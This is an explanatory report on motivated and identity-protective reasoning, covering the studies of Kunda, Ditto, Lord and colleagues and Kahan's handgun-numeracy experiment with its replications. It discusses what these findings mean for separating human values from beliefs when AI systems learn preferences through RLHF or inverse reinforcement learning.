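# Motivated and Identity-Protective Reasoning: What It Shows About Separating Human Values from Beliefs

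## Beliefs, values and what a value learner assumes

Motivated reasoning is reasoning influenced partly by the conclusion a person wants to reach. In one much-studied form, identity-protective cognition, people treat evidence in ways that keep their beliefs in line with those of a group they belong to. Psychologists study both to explain why citizens disagree about facts as well as policy. Both also matter for value learning, the attempt to infer what people want from their choices, ratings or statements so that an AI system can act on it. This inference is harder if people's beliefs depend partly on what they want, because their choices depend on their beliefs.

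Suppose a city is considering a ban on carrying concealed handguns, and two residents read the same figures from other cities. Crime fell in 200 cities with a ban and rose in 100. It fell in 100 cities without a ban and rose in 25. The resident who favours the ban looks only at the cities with one, where crime fell twice as often as it rose. The resident who opposes it also looks at the cities without one, where crime fell four times as often as it rose, and concludes that cities did better without a ban. The second reading is sounder here, but if the figures for rising and falling crime were swapped, the sounder reading would favour the ban. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave American adults a problem of this form with invented figures, and their answers split along political lines.

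If the two residents then vote, the record shows one yes and one no. The votes alone do not show why they differ. The residents may want different things, they may want the same thing but disagree about what the ban would do, or what one of them wants may have shaped what that person believes.

### Belief, value, preference

A belief is the attitude of taking something to be true. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes beliefs by their part in producing action. For example, Sydney walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is one in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory of desire is that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. Belief and desire therefore explain an action together, and many different pairs fit the same action. Someone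 who wants milk and thinks the fridge holds only milk would also walk to the fridge.

The two differ in what counts as success. A belief is true if the world is as the person believes it to be, while a desire is satisfied if the world comes to be as the person desires, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* puts the contrast. "Value" will mean here how good or bad a person holds an outcome to be for its own sake: fewer shootings, say, or the freedom to carry a gun. (In reinforcement learning the same word also means a numerical estimate of future reward, which is a different thing.)

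A preference is an evaluation that ranks one thing above another, but most preferences also depend on beliefs. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to burn it, build with it or carve it, and on whether she thinks the wood is dry. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) points out that a single utility function, which gives each outcome a score, loses some of this information. It can record that Miriam values being vaccinated and being free of flu, but not that she values the first because of the second. Her reason for valuing vaccination includes the factual belief that the vaccine prevents flu. If she gave up that belief, she would no longer prefer to be vaccinated, but she would still want to stay well.

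A stated belief is the answer a person gives when asked what they believe. It usually reflects what the person believes, but people can give an answer to show loyalty without believing it.

### How evidence should move a belief

Beliefs come in degrees, which one can write as probabilities from 0 to 1. Bayes' rule fixes how a degree of belief should change when new evidence arrives. In its odds form it is one multiplication:

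posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, before the evidence comes in. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose one resident puts the odds that handgun bans cut crime at 3 to 1 (75%), and the other puts them at 1 to 3 (25%). Both then see a new study whose result is twice as likely if bans cut crime as if they do not. The first resident should move to 6 to 1 (about 86%) and the second to 2 to 3 (40%). Both have doubled their odds and they still disagree, so continued disagreement after seeing the same evidence does not prove motivated reasoning.

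The rule forbids letting the appeal of a conclusion set the likelihood ratio. If the second resident treats the study as worthless because she dislikes its conclusion, she sets the ratio at 1 and stays at 25%. She would also stay near 25% if she had good independent grounds for distrusting the researchers, so an observer who sees only her final opinion cannot tell the two cases apart.

### Learning values from comparisons

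The most common form of value learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which AI developers use to train language models. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. First, developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. Second, they show raters a prompt with two answers, ask which is better, and fit a reward model to the results. Raters often answer on a five- or eight-point scale, which developers later reduce to a plain choice between the two answers. The reward model is usually a language model with a small added part that turns a prompt and an answer into one number. Third, the original model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Others include reinforcement learning on tasks such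 as mathematics, where a program can check the answer, while RLHF is used mainly for qualities that can't be checked this way.

The link between choices and reward is a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each option a hidden strength, and the chance that a rater picks A over B is A's share of the two strengths combined. Writing each strength as e raised to a reward r gives the standard form:

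P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

This is the logistic function of the difference in reward. If two answers have equal rewards, the chance of picking either is 50%. A one-point lead raises the chance of picking the higher-reward answer to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Adding five to every reward doesn't change these chances, because the differences stay the same. Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. For a single pair of answers, if 73% of raters pick A, the fitted reward for A is one point higher.

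There is no term for belief anywhere in this. The formula attaches reward to the answer itself, whereas people choose by the outcome they expect. Putting the expectation in gives something like:

r_A = sum over outcomes of (probability the rater gives the outcome if A) × (value the rater puts on it)

Three hypothetical raters compare answer A, which recommends the handgun ban, with answer B, which recommends leaving the law alone. B scores zero. All three raters value a fall in crime at +1 and a rise at −1, and they expect the ban to cause one or the other.

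| Rater | Belief that the ban cuts crime | Value put on losing the freedom to carry | Reward for A | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 0 | +0.6 | 65% |
| Ben | 20% | 0 | −0.6 | 35% |
| Cal | 80% | −1.2 | −0.6 | 35% |

Ana and Ben want the same thing. Cal agrees with Ana about the facts but also wants something else. Yet the fitted reward groups Ben with Cal instead of Ana, no matter how many times they make this comparison. Good evidence that the ban works would make Ben support it but would not change Cal's position, so a system that treated Ben's −0.6 as a value would keep steering him away from a policy that serves his own goals.

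Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give an example from robotics in which raters compare short clips of a robot's behaviour. A rater wants a robot on a grid to reach a treasure quickly. One clip takes the robot to the left edge, and the other is twice as long and does not reach that edge. A rater who believes the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left comes back on the right, prefers the first clip, while a rater who believes the left edge is a dead end prefers the second. The most common scoring method adds up the rewards within each clip, which assumes that beliefs about what happens next don't affect the choice. Another method allows for these beliefs but assumes they are correct. If the grid does not wrap around, that method explains the first rater's choice by inferring a large reward at the left edge, a goal the rater never had. Marklund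 and Van Roy propose a third method that can recover the goal even from mistaken raters, under conditions discussed later.

Raters' beliefs about the AI system itself can also affect which behaviour they prefer. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) imagine a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. A rater who expects the trained car to drive perfectly will choose the cliff road, but a car that learns from that choice and drives imperfectly may go over the edge. In their study with human raters, changing beliefs about the system's abilities changed which behaviour the raters preferred.

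Inverse reinforcement learning, the other main form of value learning, uses observed behaviour instead of comparisons. It assumes that people act almost optimally for their goals. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is a large limitation when the person is still learning how to act. The same limitation applies when a person has learned something false, because the method will tend to treat the error as a preference.

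### Clean inputs

There is still hope for value learning, because we sometimes know the belief behind a choice. In this report, a clean input is a choice or statement from which we can infer the person's value, either because we know the belief behind it or because that belief does not depend on the value.

A rater's values are easier to infer when the rater's beliefs are known. In an early RLHF experiment, raters watched a video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the raters approved because they thought it had taken hold. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, observe that if the developers know what the rater believed, they can attribute the approval to grasping, which is what the rater meant to reward. Their model multiplies the degree to which the rater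 believes each feature of the behaviour is present by how much the rater likes that feature, then adds the results to get the feedback. If the beliefs are known and vary enough, developers can work out from the feedback how much the rater likes each feature. If raters always believed that grasping and lifting went together, developers could learn only how much they liked the two combined.

The second route needs no direct record of the belief. If Ben doubts the ban only because of a newspaper report he happened to read, a researcher can estimate his belief from the report, or from what other readers made of it, without first knowing what Ben wants. The researcher still needs evidence of this kind, but Ben's values don't bias the estimate because his belief doesn't depend on them. If Ben instead doubts the ban partly because he prizes the freedom to carry, other readers are a poor guide to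 his belief, and the size of the error depends on how much he values that freedom, which is what the researcher is trying to find out.

Inputs to a value learner vary in how cleanly they separate values from beliefs. Lambert's example of a pure preference is a choice between two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, where nearly everything the rater cares about is on the page. A choice between two summaries of the research on gun bans is much less pure. Similarly, the statement "I want fewer people shot" is a cleaner input than "I want the ban".

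Raters may also have no preference to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many ratings on contested questions are answers people make up on the spot, and they recommend checking whether raters answer the same way when a question is repeated or reworded. This is a sensible way to filter out noise, but it would do little to detect Ben's mistaken belief, because a settled belief produces the same answer every time.

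### Three grades of fusion

The thesis that a person's values and beliefs cannot be separated (value-belief fusion, for short) covers claims of very different strength.

1. Values causally influence beliefs. A person who prizes gun ownership looks harder for flaws in a study that favours a ban, and ends up believing something different as a result.
2. Nobody can separate the two from the available data. More than one combination of values and beliefs fits everything on record equally well, as with Ben and Cal.
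3. There is one mental state with no separate parts. The question of what this person would want if the factual belief were corrected then has no answer, because there is no distinct belief to correct.

Value learning gets harder as the grade rises. Under grade 1, a learner that ignores the influence gets biased results, though better measurement may correct them. Under grade 2, it needs a different kind of data, such as Ben's and Cal's answers when asked what they think the ban would do. If grade 3 were true of some attitude, no further data would help, because there would be no value behind the attitude to learn.

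Evidence for one grade is not evidence for the next. To show that values shift beliefs, an experimenter normally has to measure a person's values and beliefs separately and find that one varies with the other. So a successful demonstration of grade 1 suggests, if anything, that grade 2 does not hold for that experiment's data. Grade 2 can also hold without grade 1. Ben's values don't affect his belief in the table, but his choices still don't reveal that belief. Grade 2 does not establish grade 3 either. Two numbers that add up to ten are still two separate numbers, even though the sum alone isn't enough to work out either one.

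Grade 3 needs its own support, from an account of what mental states are. One old view holds that wanting something is the same as believing it is good. The philosopher David Lewis argued that a version of this view leads to contradictions within a standard form of decision theory, and others have defended reformulated versions. But even if the view is right, it falls short of grade 3. Wanting fewer shootings would be the belief that fewer shootings would be good, which is still a different belief from the belief that a handgun ban would reduce shootings.

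## The view that wishes steer reasoning about facts

Early social psychologists assumed that people tend to believe what they want to believe. In the 1970s critics pointed out that every experiment meant to show this had another possible explanation. A student who fails a test and calls it unfair may be protecting her pride, but if she did well on every earlier test, she also has good reason to doubt this one. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Ziva Kunda (1990) thought the dispute had lasted so long partly because researchers had not worked out how a wish could change a belief. Psychologists still start from her answer, which belongs to the first grade of fusion, where values influence beliefs.

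### How a wish could change a belief

Kunda distinguishes two kinds of goal. A person with an accuracy goal wants to reach the correct conclusion, whatever it is, while a person with a directional goal wants to reach a particular conclusion. An accuracy goal tends to make people use the memories and rules of inference that seem most appropriate, and a directional goal tends to make them use those that seem most likely to lead to the conclusion they want.

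A student who wants to believe that she will do well at university might search her memory and recall her successes more readily than her failures. From what she recalls, she builds new beliefs, such as that outgoing people like her probably get better marks because they ask for help. She judges evidence by whichever standards suit her, taking a small survey seriously if it is encouraging and complaining about the sample size if it isn't. All this feels like ordinary thinking to her, which Kunda calls the "illusion of objectivity". She doesn't notice that she has used only part of what she knows, or that with a different wish she might have argued for the opposite.

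People reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that they think would persuade a neutral observer. A student who has failed every exam she has ever taken will probably have to accept that her prospects are poor.

An experiment by Kunda and Klein illustrates both the bias and its limit. Participants expected to play a history trivia game with another person as either their partner or their opponent. They first saw a sample of this person's answers, all correct. Those expecting a partner rated the person as better at history than those expecting an opponent did. Those expecting an opponent also thought that the average student was better at the game and that luck mattered more, and both beliefs make a perfect score less impressive. Yet even they rated the person as above average. The experimenters assigned the roles at random, so there is no reason to think the two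 groups started out with different beliefs.

In other experiments, researchers led people to see either introversion or extraversion as desirable, then asked them to recall their own behaviour. Those led to value introversion recalled more introverted behaviour, and recalled it sooner, than those led to value extraversion. The influence was again limited. When the researchers selected extraverts and introverts beforehand, both groups shifted their view of themselves towards the trait they had been led to value, but the extraverts still rated themselves as much more extraverted than the introverts did.

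Kunda admits that most of the evidence for her mechanism is indirect, and later work has done little to strengthen the part about memory. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) cites a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) in which people remembered information better when it suited their preferences. The effect was small and varied a lot between studies. The theory's predictions about memory are also hard to pin down. Someone who likes a politician might forget a scandal, or might remember it well in order to explain it away, and a psychologist could call either motivated.

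A wish can also change which rule a person applies, sometimes for the better. In one well-known puzzle, a witness says that the car in a hit-and-run accident was green, and people have to judge how likely this is from the witness's reliability and the share of cars that are green. They typically ignore the share. Ginossar and Trope (1987) asked some participants to answer as the lawyer for the green car company, and they took it into account. The resident who opposed the handgun ban did something similar by checking the cities without a ban. Kunda points out that the "lawyers" may simply have thought harder, since the experiment could not show whether they would have dropped the rule if it had hurt their client.

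Kunda studied how people judge scientific evidence about caffeine. In one study, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but only when the article described the risk as serious. Men showed no such difference, although they had presumably heard the same things about caffeine. In a later experiment by Kunda and Sherman, participants read about a study finding that caffeine either sped up or slowed down a serious disease. Those who had reason to dislike the conclusion listed fewer strengths in the study's methods and rated the methods as less sound, but they could still tell the stronger parts of the methods from the weaker ones.

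Accuracy goals usually make people more careful. For example, participants who expect to justify their judgements to others rely less on first impressions, but only if they know this before they see the information. Telling them afterwards makes no difference, even if they have yet to give their judgement. This suggests that the goal changes how people take in information. Kunda suspected that people who want both to be accurate and to reach a particular conclusion might be more biased, because they could put the extra effort into building a better case for that conclusion, but in 1990 nobody had seriously tested this.

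The illusion of objectivity is a problem for value learning because there is little point in asking raters whether their wishes have influenced their beliefs if they cannot tell. The limit on motivated reasoning is more encouraging. It implies that wishes can influence beliefs most where the evidence is open to interpretation, and Hutmacher and colleagues report that motivated reasoning does seem to be most common there. A rater's politics should have little influence on their belief about whether a particular shop sells handguns, but could have a good deal of influence on their belief about what a ban would do to crime.

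### Uneven scrutiny

Peter Ditto, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, places more emphasis on effort. In his account, people accept welcome information quickly but examine unwelcome information closely, and so often find a reason to reject it. Hutmacher and colleagues describe the difference between Ditto's and Kunda's accounts as one of quantity versus quality of thinking, and they note that both could be involved.

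Uneven scrutiny is enough to distort beliefs even if every check is fair. Suppose each side of a question has ten studies, and a careful reader would find serious flaws in three of them. Someone who checks only the unwelcome studies will end up with ten studies for the favoured view and seven against it. All of this person's criticisms are correct, so an observer who checked them one by one would find nothing wrong.

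Ditto and Lopez tested the idea in *Motivated Skepticism* (1992). In one experiment, participants turned over cards with information about a student until they felt able to judge him. According to a summary on Decision Science News, people who liked the student kept looking for something nice to say about him, while people who disliked him gave up after a few cards.

A better-known experiment in the same paper used a fake medical test. Participants tested their saliva with a strip that would supposedly reveal an enzyme deficiency. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. The experimenters told some participants that an unchanged strip meant they had the deficiency, and told others that it meant they were healthy. Those told that it meant a deficiency waited longer before accepting the result and were more likely to repeat the test.

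Surprise could explain some of this. Students generally expect to be healthy, so they find a bad result less plausible as well as less welcome, and taking a second look at it would be sensible. Kunda raised this objection to earlier studies that used a fictitious enzyme deficiency. In those studies, people told they had the deficiency rated the test as less accurate and the condition as less serious. Ditto (2019), in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, replies that some experiments, including the 1992 ones, made prior beliefs equal across conditions and still found the effect, which would mean that surprise is not the whole explanation.

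### Mixed evidence on capital punishment

The classic political experiment is Lord, Ross and Lepper's *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979), which argued that people with strong opinions accept evidence for their side at face value and examine evidence against it critically. The researchers picked 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of capital punishment from 151 Stanford undergraduates. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it does not. The researchers varied which method went with which finding, so the quality of the methods could not explain the results. For each study, the students saw the result first, then a fuller description with criticisms, and rated how well the study was conducted on a scale from −8 to 8.

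Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the experiment online with 118 people. The average ratings of quality were:

| | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, replication | Opponents, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study finding that it deters | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.02 | −0.56 |
| Study finding that it does not | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.78 | 2.25 |

In both experiments, each side rated the study it agreed with 1.8 to 3.2 points higher. This part of the original finding looks solid, although Kunda notes that the students received a list of criticisms, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have thought of any themselves.

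Lord and colleagues also concluded that mixed evidence pushes the two sides further apart. After reading both studies, supporters said they had become more favourable to capital punishment, by 1.5 points on average, and opponents said less favourable, by 1.7. This conclusion has much weaker support. The students were estimating how much their own opinions had changed. Later researchers measured opinions before and after, and according to Guess and Coppock, none of those replications found the two sides moving apart. They also randomly assigned other participants to receive different amounts of evidence for and against, and both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence they received. There is a hint of this in the 1979 data, where both sides moved towards each study's finding when they had seen only the result.

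People can rate a study as poor and still learn from it, so a harsh rating is weak evidence that a person's belief won't change. But a reward model is trained on the ratings themselves. If raters mark down answers whose conclusions they dislike, the model will learn from those low ratings even if the raters' beliefs are changing sensibly.

### How large the bias is

*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 experiments with 18,815 American participants to measure partisan bias, the tendency to judge the same information more favourably when it suits one's political side. Some experiments changed the content of the information, as Lord and colleagues did, while others changed its source, for example by telling people that either Democrats or Republicans in Congress supported a welfare policy. The meta-analysis excluded experiments that measured only people's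 general opinions afterwards, because those can differ simply because people began with different views.

The average correlation between political fit and favourable judgement was r = .245, where 0 would mean that political fit made no difference. Squaring r shows that political fit accounts for roughly 6% of the variation in judgements, a figure that makes the effect easy to underestimate. If half of all participants see information that suits their side, and half of all judgements are favourable, an r of .245 means that about 62% of people judge the information favourably when it suits their side and about 38% do when it doesn't.

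One rating is therefore very weak evidence of whether a particular rater was biased. But collecting more ratings from the same people would not average out the bias as it would random error, because the bias pushes people on the same side in the same direction.

The effect also varies a lot across studies. Ditto and colleagues estimate that 95% of true effects lie between .003 and .486. At the bottom of that range political fit makes almost no difference, while at the top the split would be about 74% to 26%. None of the explanations they tested, including the topic and the type of participant, clearly accounted for the variation. The average was .266 in published studies and .139 in the nine unpublished ones, so the true average may be somewhat below .245. However, a standard statistical check for missing studies showed no sign of a problem.

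Liberals and conservatives were about equally biased on average (.235 and .255), but not in every experiment. In the handgun experiment by Kahan and colleagues, the figure was .352 for conservatives and .072 for liberals. In another gun control experiment, by MacCoun and Paletz, it was .270 for liberals and −.248 for conservatives, meaning the conservatives judged research that went against their side more favorably.

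### The dispute over the meta-analysis

Baron and Jost argued in *False Equivalence* (2019) that, among other problems, the topics were a small and unrepresentative set, which researchers had picked partly because they would show similar bias on both sides. Ditto and the same co-authors replied in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* that most of the experimenters weren't comparing liberals with conservatives. Most hadn't reported separate results for the two groups, so the team had to ask them for the data. The topics also included many of the most contentious ones in American politics, such as abortion, immigration and global warming. This is a good answer to the suggestion of cherry-picking, but it doesn't show that bias would be similar on both sides for political topics in general. Ditto agrees that nobody knows whether the list is representative.

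Baron and Jost's more serious objection was that the experiments may not show bias, because it is rational to judge new information in the light of what one already believes. Ditto accepts that prior beliefs should affect a person's final opinion. But if people also use those beliefs to judge a study's quality, they will reject sound evidence whenever it contradicts their beliefs, and no evidence could correct a mistake. Ditto adds that some experiments have traced the harsher treatment of unwelcome information to people's emotional reactions, which would not be expected from a purely rational process.

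The reply cites three experiments whose results are hard to explain by prior beliefs. People judged the same ballot mark, dirty campaign trick or protest differently depending on whose side it helped. They may reasonably expect the other party to play more dirty tricks, but that is no reason to think a given trick is dirtier when that party plays it. The evidence from the three experiments is uneven, however. The meta-analysis lists the protest experiment at .366, the campaign tricks at .194 and the ballot experiment at only .041, which is not distinguishable from zero.

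Ditto also reports a survey of 401 Americans, more than 90% of whom called results like these biased. That shows "biased" fits ordinary usage, but it can't settle what is rational. Ditto concedes that it can be sensible to follow a trusted party on unfamiliar policies. This matters because 27 of the 51 experiments changed the source and not the content. But the average effect was almost the same in those experiments (.251) as in the ones that changed the content (.236).

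Baron and Jost's remaining objection was that psychologists are under more pressure to treat left and right as equivalent than to favour the left. Ditto answers that both pressures could exist, and that similar bias on the two sides does not show which side has better policies or more accurate beliefs. One side could be more accurate without being less biased if it had better sources. An individual can likewise hold a false belief because of poor sources, so a value learner should not take the belief as a sign that the person wanted it to be true.

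### Where the field stands

Everyone in this exchange accepts that people judge congenial information more favourably, but they disagree about why. A 2025 review by Ditto and colleagues, quoted by Hutmacher and colleagues, describes the "deep entanglement between priors and desires". Partisans usually both expect and want congenial information to be true, so either the expectation or the desire could explain a favourable judgement. Celniker and Ditto measured expectation and desire separately and found that both contributed.

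Hutmacher and colleagues think that the field has long had its main ideas and needs to understand them better rather than replace them. They find the clearest evidence for motivated reasoning in how people evaluate information once they have it. It is less clear whether wishes also distort how people then adjust their beliefs. Some studies have found that people adjust more after good news than after bad, but critics argue that the experimental designs alone could produce this pattern. Wishes may instead affect only what people look at and how they judge it, with beliefs following automatically. If so, researchers would learn more by asking people how strong they think each piece of evidence is than by asking only for their conclusions.

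It is also unclear which wishes matter. Kunda included any preference about the outcome, such as the wish to keep enjoying coffee. Hutmacher and colleagues lean towards the view that the person's identity matters most. On that view, a report that coffee is unhealthy threatens a coffee drinker's picture of herself as well as her enjoyment, and the more central a belief is to that picture, the harder she will defend it. This fits the political findings, and Kahan's account of group loyalty develops a similar idea. But researchers have also found signs of motivated reasoning in simple learning tasks unrelated to the self, and they don't yet know whether the same mechanism is responsible.

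## The view that factual beliefs protect a place in a group

Dan Kahan, a professor at Yale Law School, argues that many political beliefs are motivated by a wish to stay in good standing with a group, which is called identity-protective cognition. Someone who doubts that a handgun ban would cut crime may not care much about guns, but if her friends and colleagues all doubt it, agreeing with them makes her life easier. In Bayesian terms, Kahan claims that group loyalty helps set the likelihood ratio a person gives to new evidence.

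### Why a false belief can pay

Kahan and colleagues argue that an ordinary citizen who is wrong about climate change is not harmed by the error, because her vote, purchases and conversations have too little influence to affect the climate or climate policy. But if her friends treat a position on climate change as a sign of loyalty, she could lose their trust, and perhaps even her livelihood, by taking the other side. She therefore has an interest in reading the evidence in a way that keeps her in agreement with them.

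When everyone does this, the public is slow to agree on facts it needs for sensible policy, and people on all sides live with the risks. Nobody can fix this alone, since a person who changed her mind would lose friends and the policy would stay the same. Kahan and colleagues call this a "tragedy of the science communications commons", after the story of herders who each gain by adding animals to a shared pasture and together ruin it.

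On this view, few facts become signs of loyalty. Americans don't split along political lines over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections or whether mobile phones give off dangerous radiation. On such questions, people of ordinary ability usually reach the conclusion the evidence supports, largely because they are good at working out whom to trust. If this is right, identity-protective cognition should leave most of raters' judgements unaffected but strongly affect those on a small number of contested topics.

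The argument that a mistaken belief does its holder little harm works best for national policy, where one person's opinion makes no difference. It works less well for some of Kahan's own examples, such as the dispute over whether vaccinating girls against HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer, would encourage unprotected sex. Parents decide whether to vaccinate their own daughters, so a mistake could harm someone close to them. Either group loyalty sometimes outweighs a personal stake, or something else is keeping the disagreement going.

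A person could also repeat the group's view in public while privately following the evidence, because her friends can react only to what they see and hear. The social penalties that Kahan describes explain why she would express the group's view, but unless pretending is difficult or unpleasant to keep up, they don't explain why she would believe it.

Kahan's account changes what a value-learning system can infer from a motivated belief. Suppose Ben doubts the handgun ban because his friends do. His doubt depends on valuing their good opinion, not the freedom to carry a gun. A system that took his vote against the ban as evidence that he values guns would be wrong about him, and probably about many of his friends.

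### Two scales for values

Kahan often identifies the groups by two scales of values instead of by party membership. The scale from hierarchy to egalitarianism measures how far a person approves of ranked social orders, such as those in armies, churches and large companies. The scale from individualism to communitarianism measures whether a person thinks people should look after themselves or owe each other support. The scales are separate, so someone can favour both strict ranks and strong duties to the community.

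People get their scores by agreeing or disagreeing with a list of statements. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, used 13 statements for hierarchy and 17 for individualism. One hierarchy statement is that criminals and "welfare cheats" get all the breaks while the average citizen pays, and one individualism statement is that successful business people have a right to enjoy their wealth as they like.

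In American disputes about guns and the environment, hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians tend to be on opposite sides. The first group is more common among Republicans and the second among Democrats, but people who score strongly on these values are often not strong partisans. Kahan and colleagues used party and ideology in their handgun experiment because other researchers do, and they report that the value scales gave the same results, but more pronounced.

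Connor and colleagues tested whether the scales predict how people read evidence about immigration. They recruited 746 people, mostly British, and gave some of them invented figures on whether a stricter entry policy had made recent immigrants more or less radical. Egalitarian and communitarian participants were generally more likely to read the figures correctly. But when the figures showed that the strict policy worked, they did worse, and hierarchical and individualist participants did better. Both scales predicted this pattern, although the evidence was modest (p = .03 and .04) and the sample was less than half the planned 1,600.

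The scales measure factual beliefs as well as values. Whether welfare cheats get all the breaks is partly a question of fact, and a person might agree that they do because of a news story about fraud, without favoring hierarchy. So when a hierarchy score predicts a belief about immigration, some of the link may be between two factual beliefs. This weakens the scales as evidence for the first grade of fusion.

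### The handgun experiment

*Motivated numeracy*, by Kahan and colleagues, compares two explanations of why the public disagrees about facts. One is that people find the evidence hard to understand, in which case those who are better with numbers should disagree less. The other is that people are protecting their place in a group, in which case those who are better with numbers may disagree more, because they have more skill to use in defending the group's view.

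The researchers recruited 1,111 American adults in 2013 and measured their numeracy, meaning both the ability to reason with numbers and the inclination to do so, with nine word problems. Each person then read about one invented study. For some it was a study of handgun bans, with these results:

| | Cities where crime increased | Cities where crime decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Banned carrying concealed handguns | 223 | 75 |
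| Had no ban | 107 | 21 |

The raw counts make the ban look harmful. As with the two residents' figures, the sound reading compares cities with a ban to cities without one, here as proportions:

With a ban: 223 / (223 + 75) = 74.8% of cities had more crime

Without a ban: 107 / (107 + 21) = 83.6% of cities had more crime

Crime rose in a smaller share of the cities with a ban than in those without one, so the correct answer was that cities with a ban were more likely to see crime fall. Other participants saw the same numbers with the two column headings swapped, which made the opposite answer correct. The other two versions were about a new skin cream and used the same four numbers for patients whose rash got better or worse after two weeks. The researchers chose the numbers so that both common shortcuts, comparing 223 with 75 or 223 with 107, would always lead to the wrong answer.

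Overall, 59% of people answered incorrectly. On the skin-cream problem, people's politics made no meaningful difference, but numeracy helped a great deal. Among people in the top tenth for numeracy, 75% got the skin-cream problem right, but only 57% got the handgun problem right. Liberal Democrats were more accurate when the figures showed that the ban reduced crime, and conservative Republicans were more accurate when they showed that it increased crime.

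Surprisingly, this political gap grew with numeracy. Among people with low numeracy (three problems right), those whose side the correct answer favored were 25 percentage points more likely to find it than those on the other side. Among people with high numeracy (seven right), the gap was 45 points. The next table shows why, by listing how many percentage points more likely the highly numerate were to answer correctly than less numerate people on the same side.

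| | Correct answer suits their side | Correct answer goes against their side |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative Republicans | +21 | +3 |
| Liberal Democrats | +32 | +11 |

Kahan and colleagues think that people began with a shortcut. Even the highly numerate stopped there and got the problem wrong if they liked the answer, but if they disliked it, they worked out the proportions and found that the figures supported their side. This is close to Ditto's idea of uneven scrutiny. It also suggests that not everyone was giving their party's answer without looking at the figures. If they had been, less numerate people would have done as well as the highly numerate whenever their party's answer was correct.

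The gap grew from 25 to 45 points, but that growth has a margin of error of 16 points, so the true growth could be as small as 4. The highly numerate group was also small, since only about a tenth of the sample scored seven or more. That left around 30 highly numerate people for each version of the problem, split between the political sides.

A person of average politics and numeracy was 26 percentage points more likely to be right when the figures showed that the ban increased crime. Kahan and colleagues had not predicted this, and they suggest that many people of all political views expected a ban to fail. If so, expectations can affect how people read a table even without group loyalty. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024) questions whether Kahan's proposed mechanism supports his thesis. Someone who double-checks only surprising answers would produce much the same results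 as someone who double-checks only unwelcome ones.

### The replication record

Kahan's experiment reported that people read the figures more accurately when the correct answer suited their side, and that this bias was greater among the more numerate. Most later experiments also found the bias, but most did not find that it increased with numeracy.

The best-known early failure to replicate the motivated numeracy effect was a small study by Ballarini and Sloman (2017), *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*. They gave 76 Brown University students nine problems each, on topics that included gun control, affirmative action and police training. The students were biased towards the answers that suited their politics, but the more numerate students were no more biased than the rest. The main analysis used only 55 students, and about 1% of the full group called themselves conservative.

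Ballarini and Sloman wrote in their abstract that they had "failed to replicate" the numeracy effect. Kahan objected in emails to them, which appear in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. He argued that their sample had too few people, and too little variety in politics and numeracy, to test his finding. Ballarini agreed that "replication" was the wrong word. Sloman at first agreed that he and Ballarini had not failed to replicate any particular study of Kahan's, but then stood by the published wording. He pointed out that each student had solved several problems, which partly made up for the small sample.

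Gelman and the psychologist Mark Brandt both sided with Kahan, Brandt in a guest post on Kahan's website. Brandt explained that giving each student more problems helps in comparing one problem with another, but does little for comparing numerate people with less numerate people, or liberals with conservatives, because that requires more people. Kahan was right about this study, since a null result from 55 students, almost none of them conservative, provides very little evidence about the numeracy effect.

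Larger studies followed. Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, fixed their methods in advance and used a sample large enough to have a good chance of detecting the effect. They found the bias towards congenial answers, but did not clearly reproduce the extra bias among the numerate. Connor and colleagues did not find it either, with an estimate close to zero. But their numeracy test was rather easy (the average score was 5.4 out of 7), so it may not have separated the very numerate from the fairly numerate. Unlike Kahan, they also asked everyone to spend ten minutes researching the topic before seeing the figures.

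Some replications support Kahan. Kahan and Peters repeated the original experiment with 1,596 people and found the effect again, and an independent team found it in Australia using figures about climate change. Connor and colleagues count two further American studies as successes. Kahan and Peters argued that the failed replications used samples that were too small or unrepresentative, and that a fair test needed a large, representative sample of Americans.

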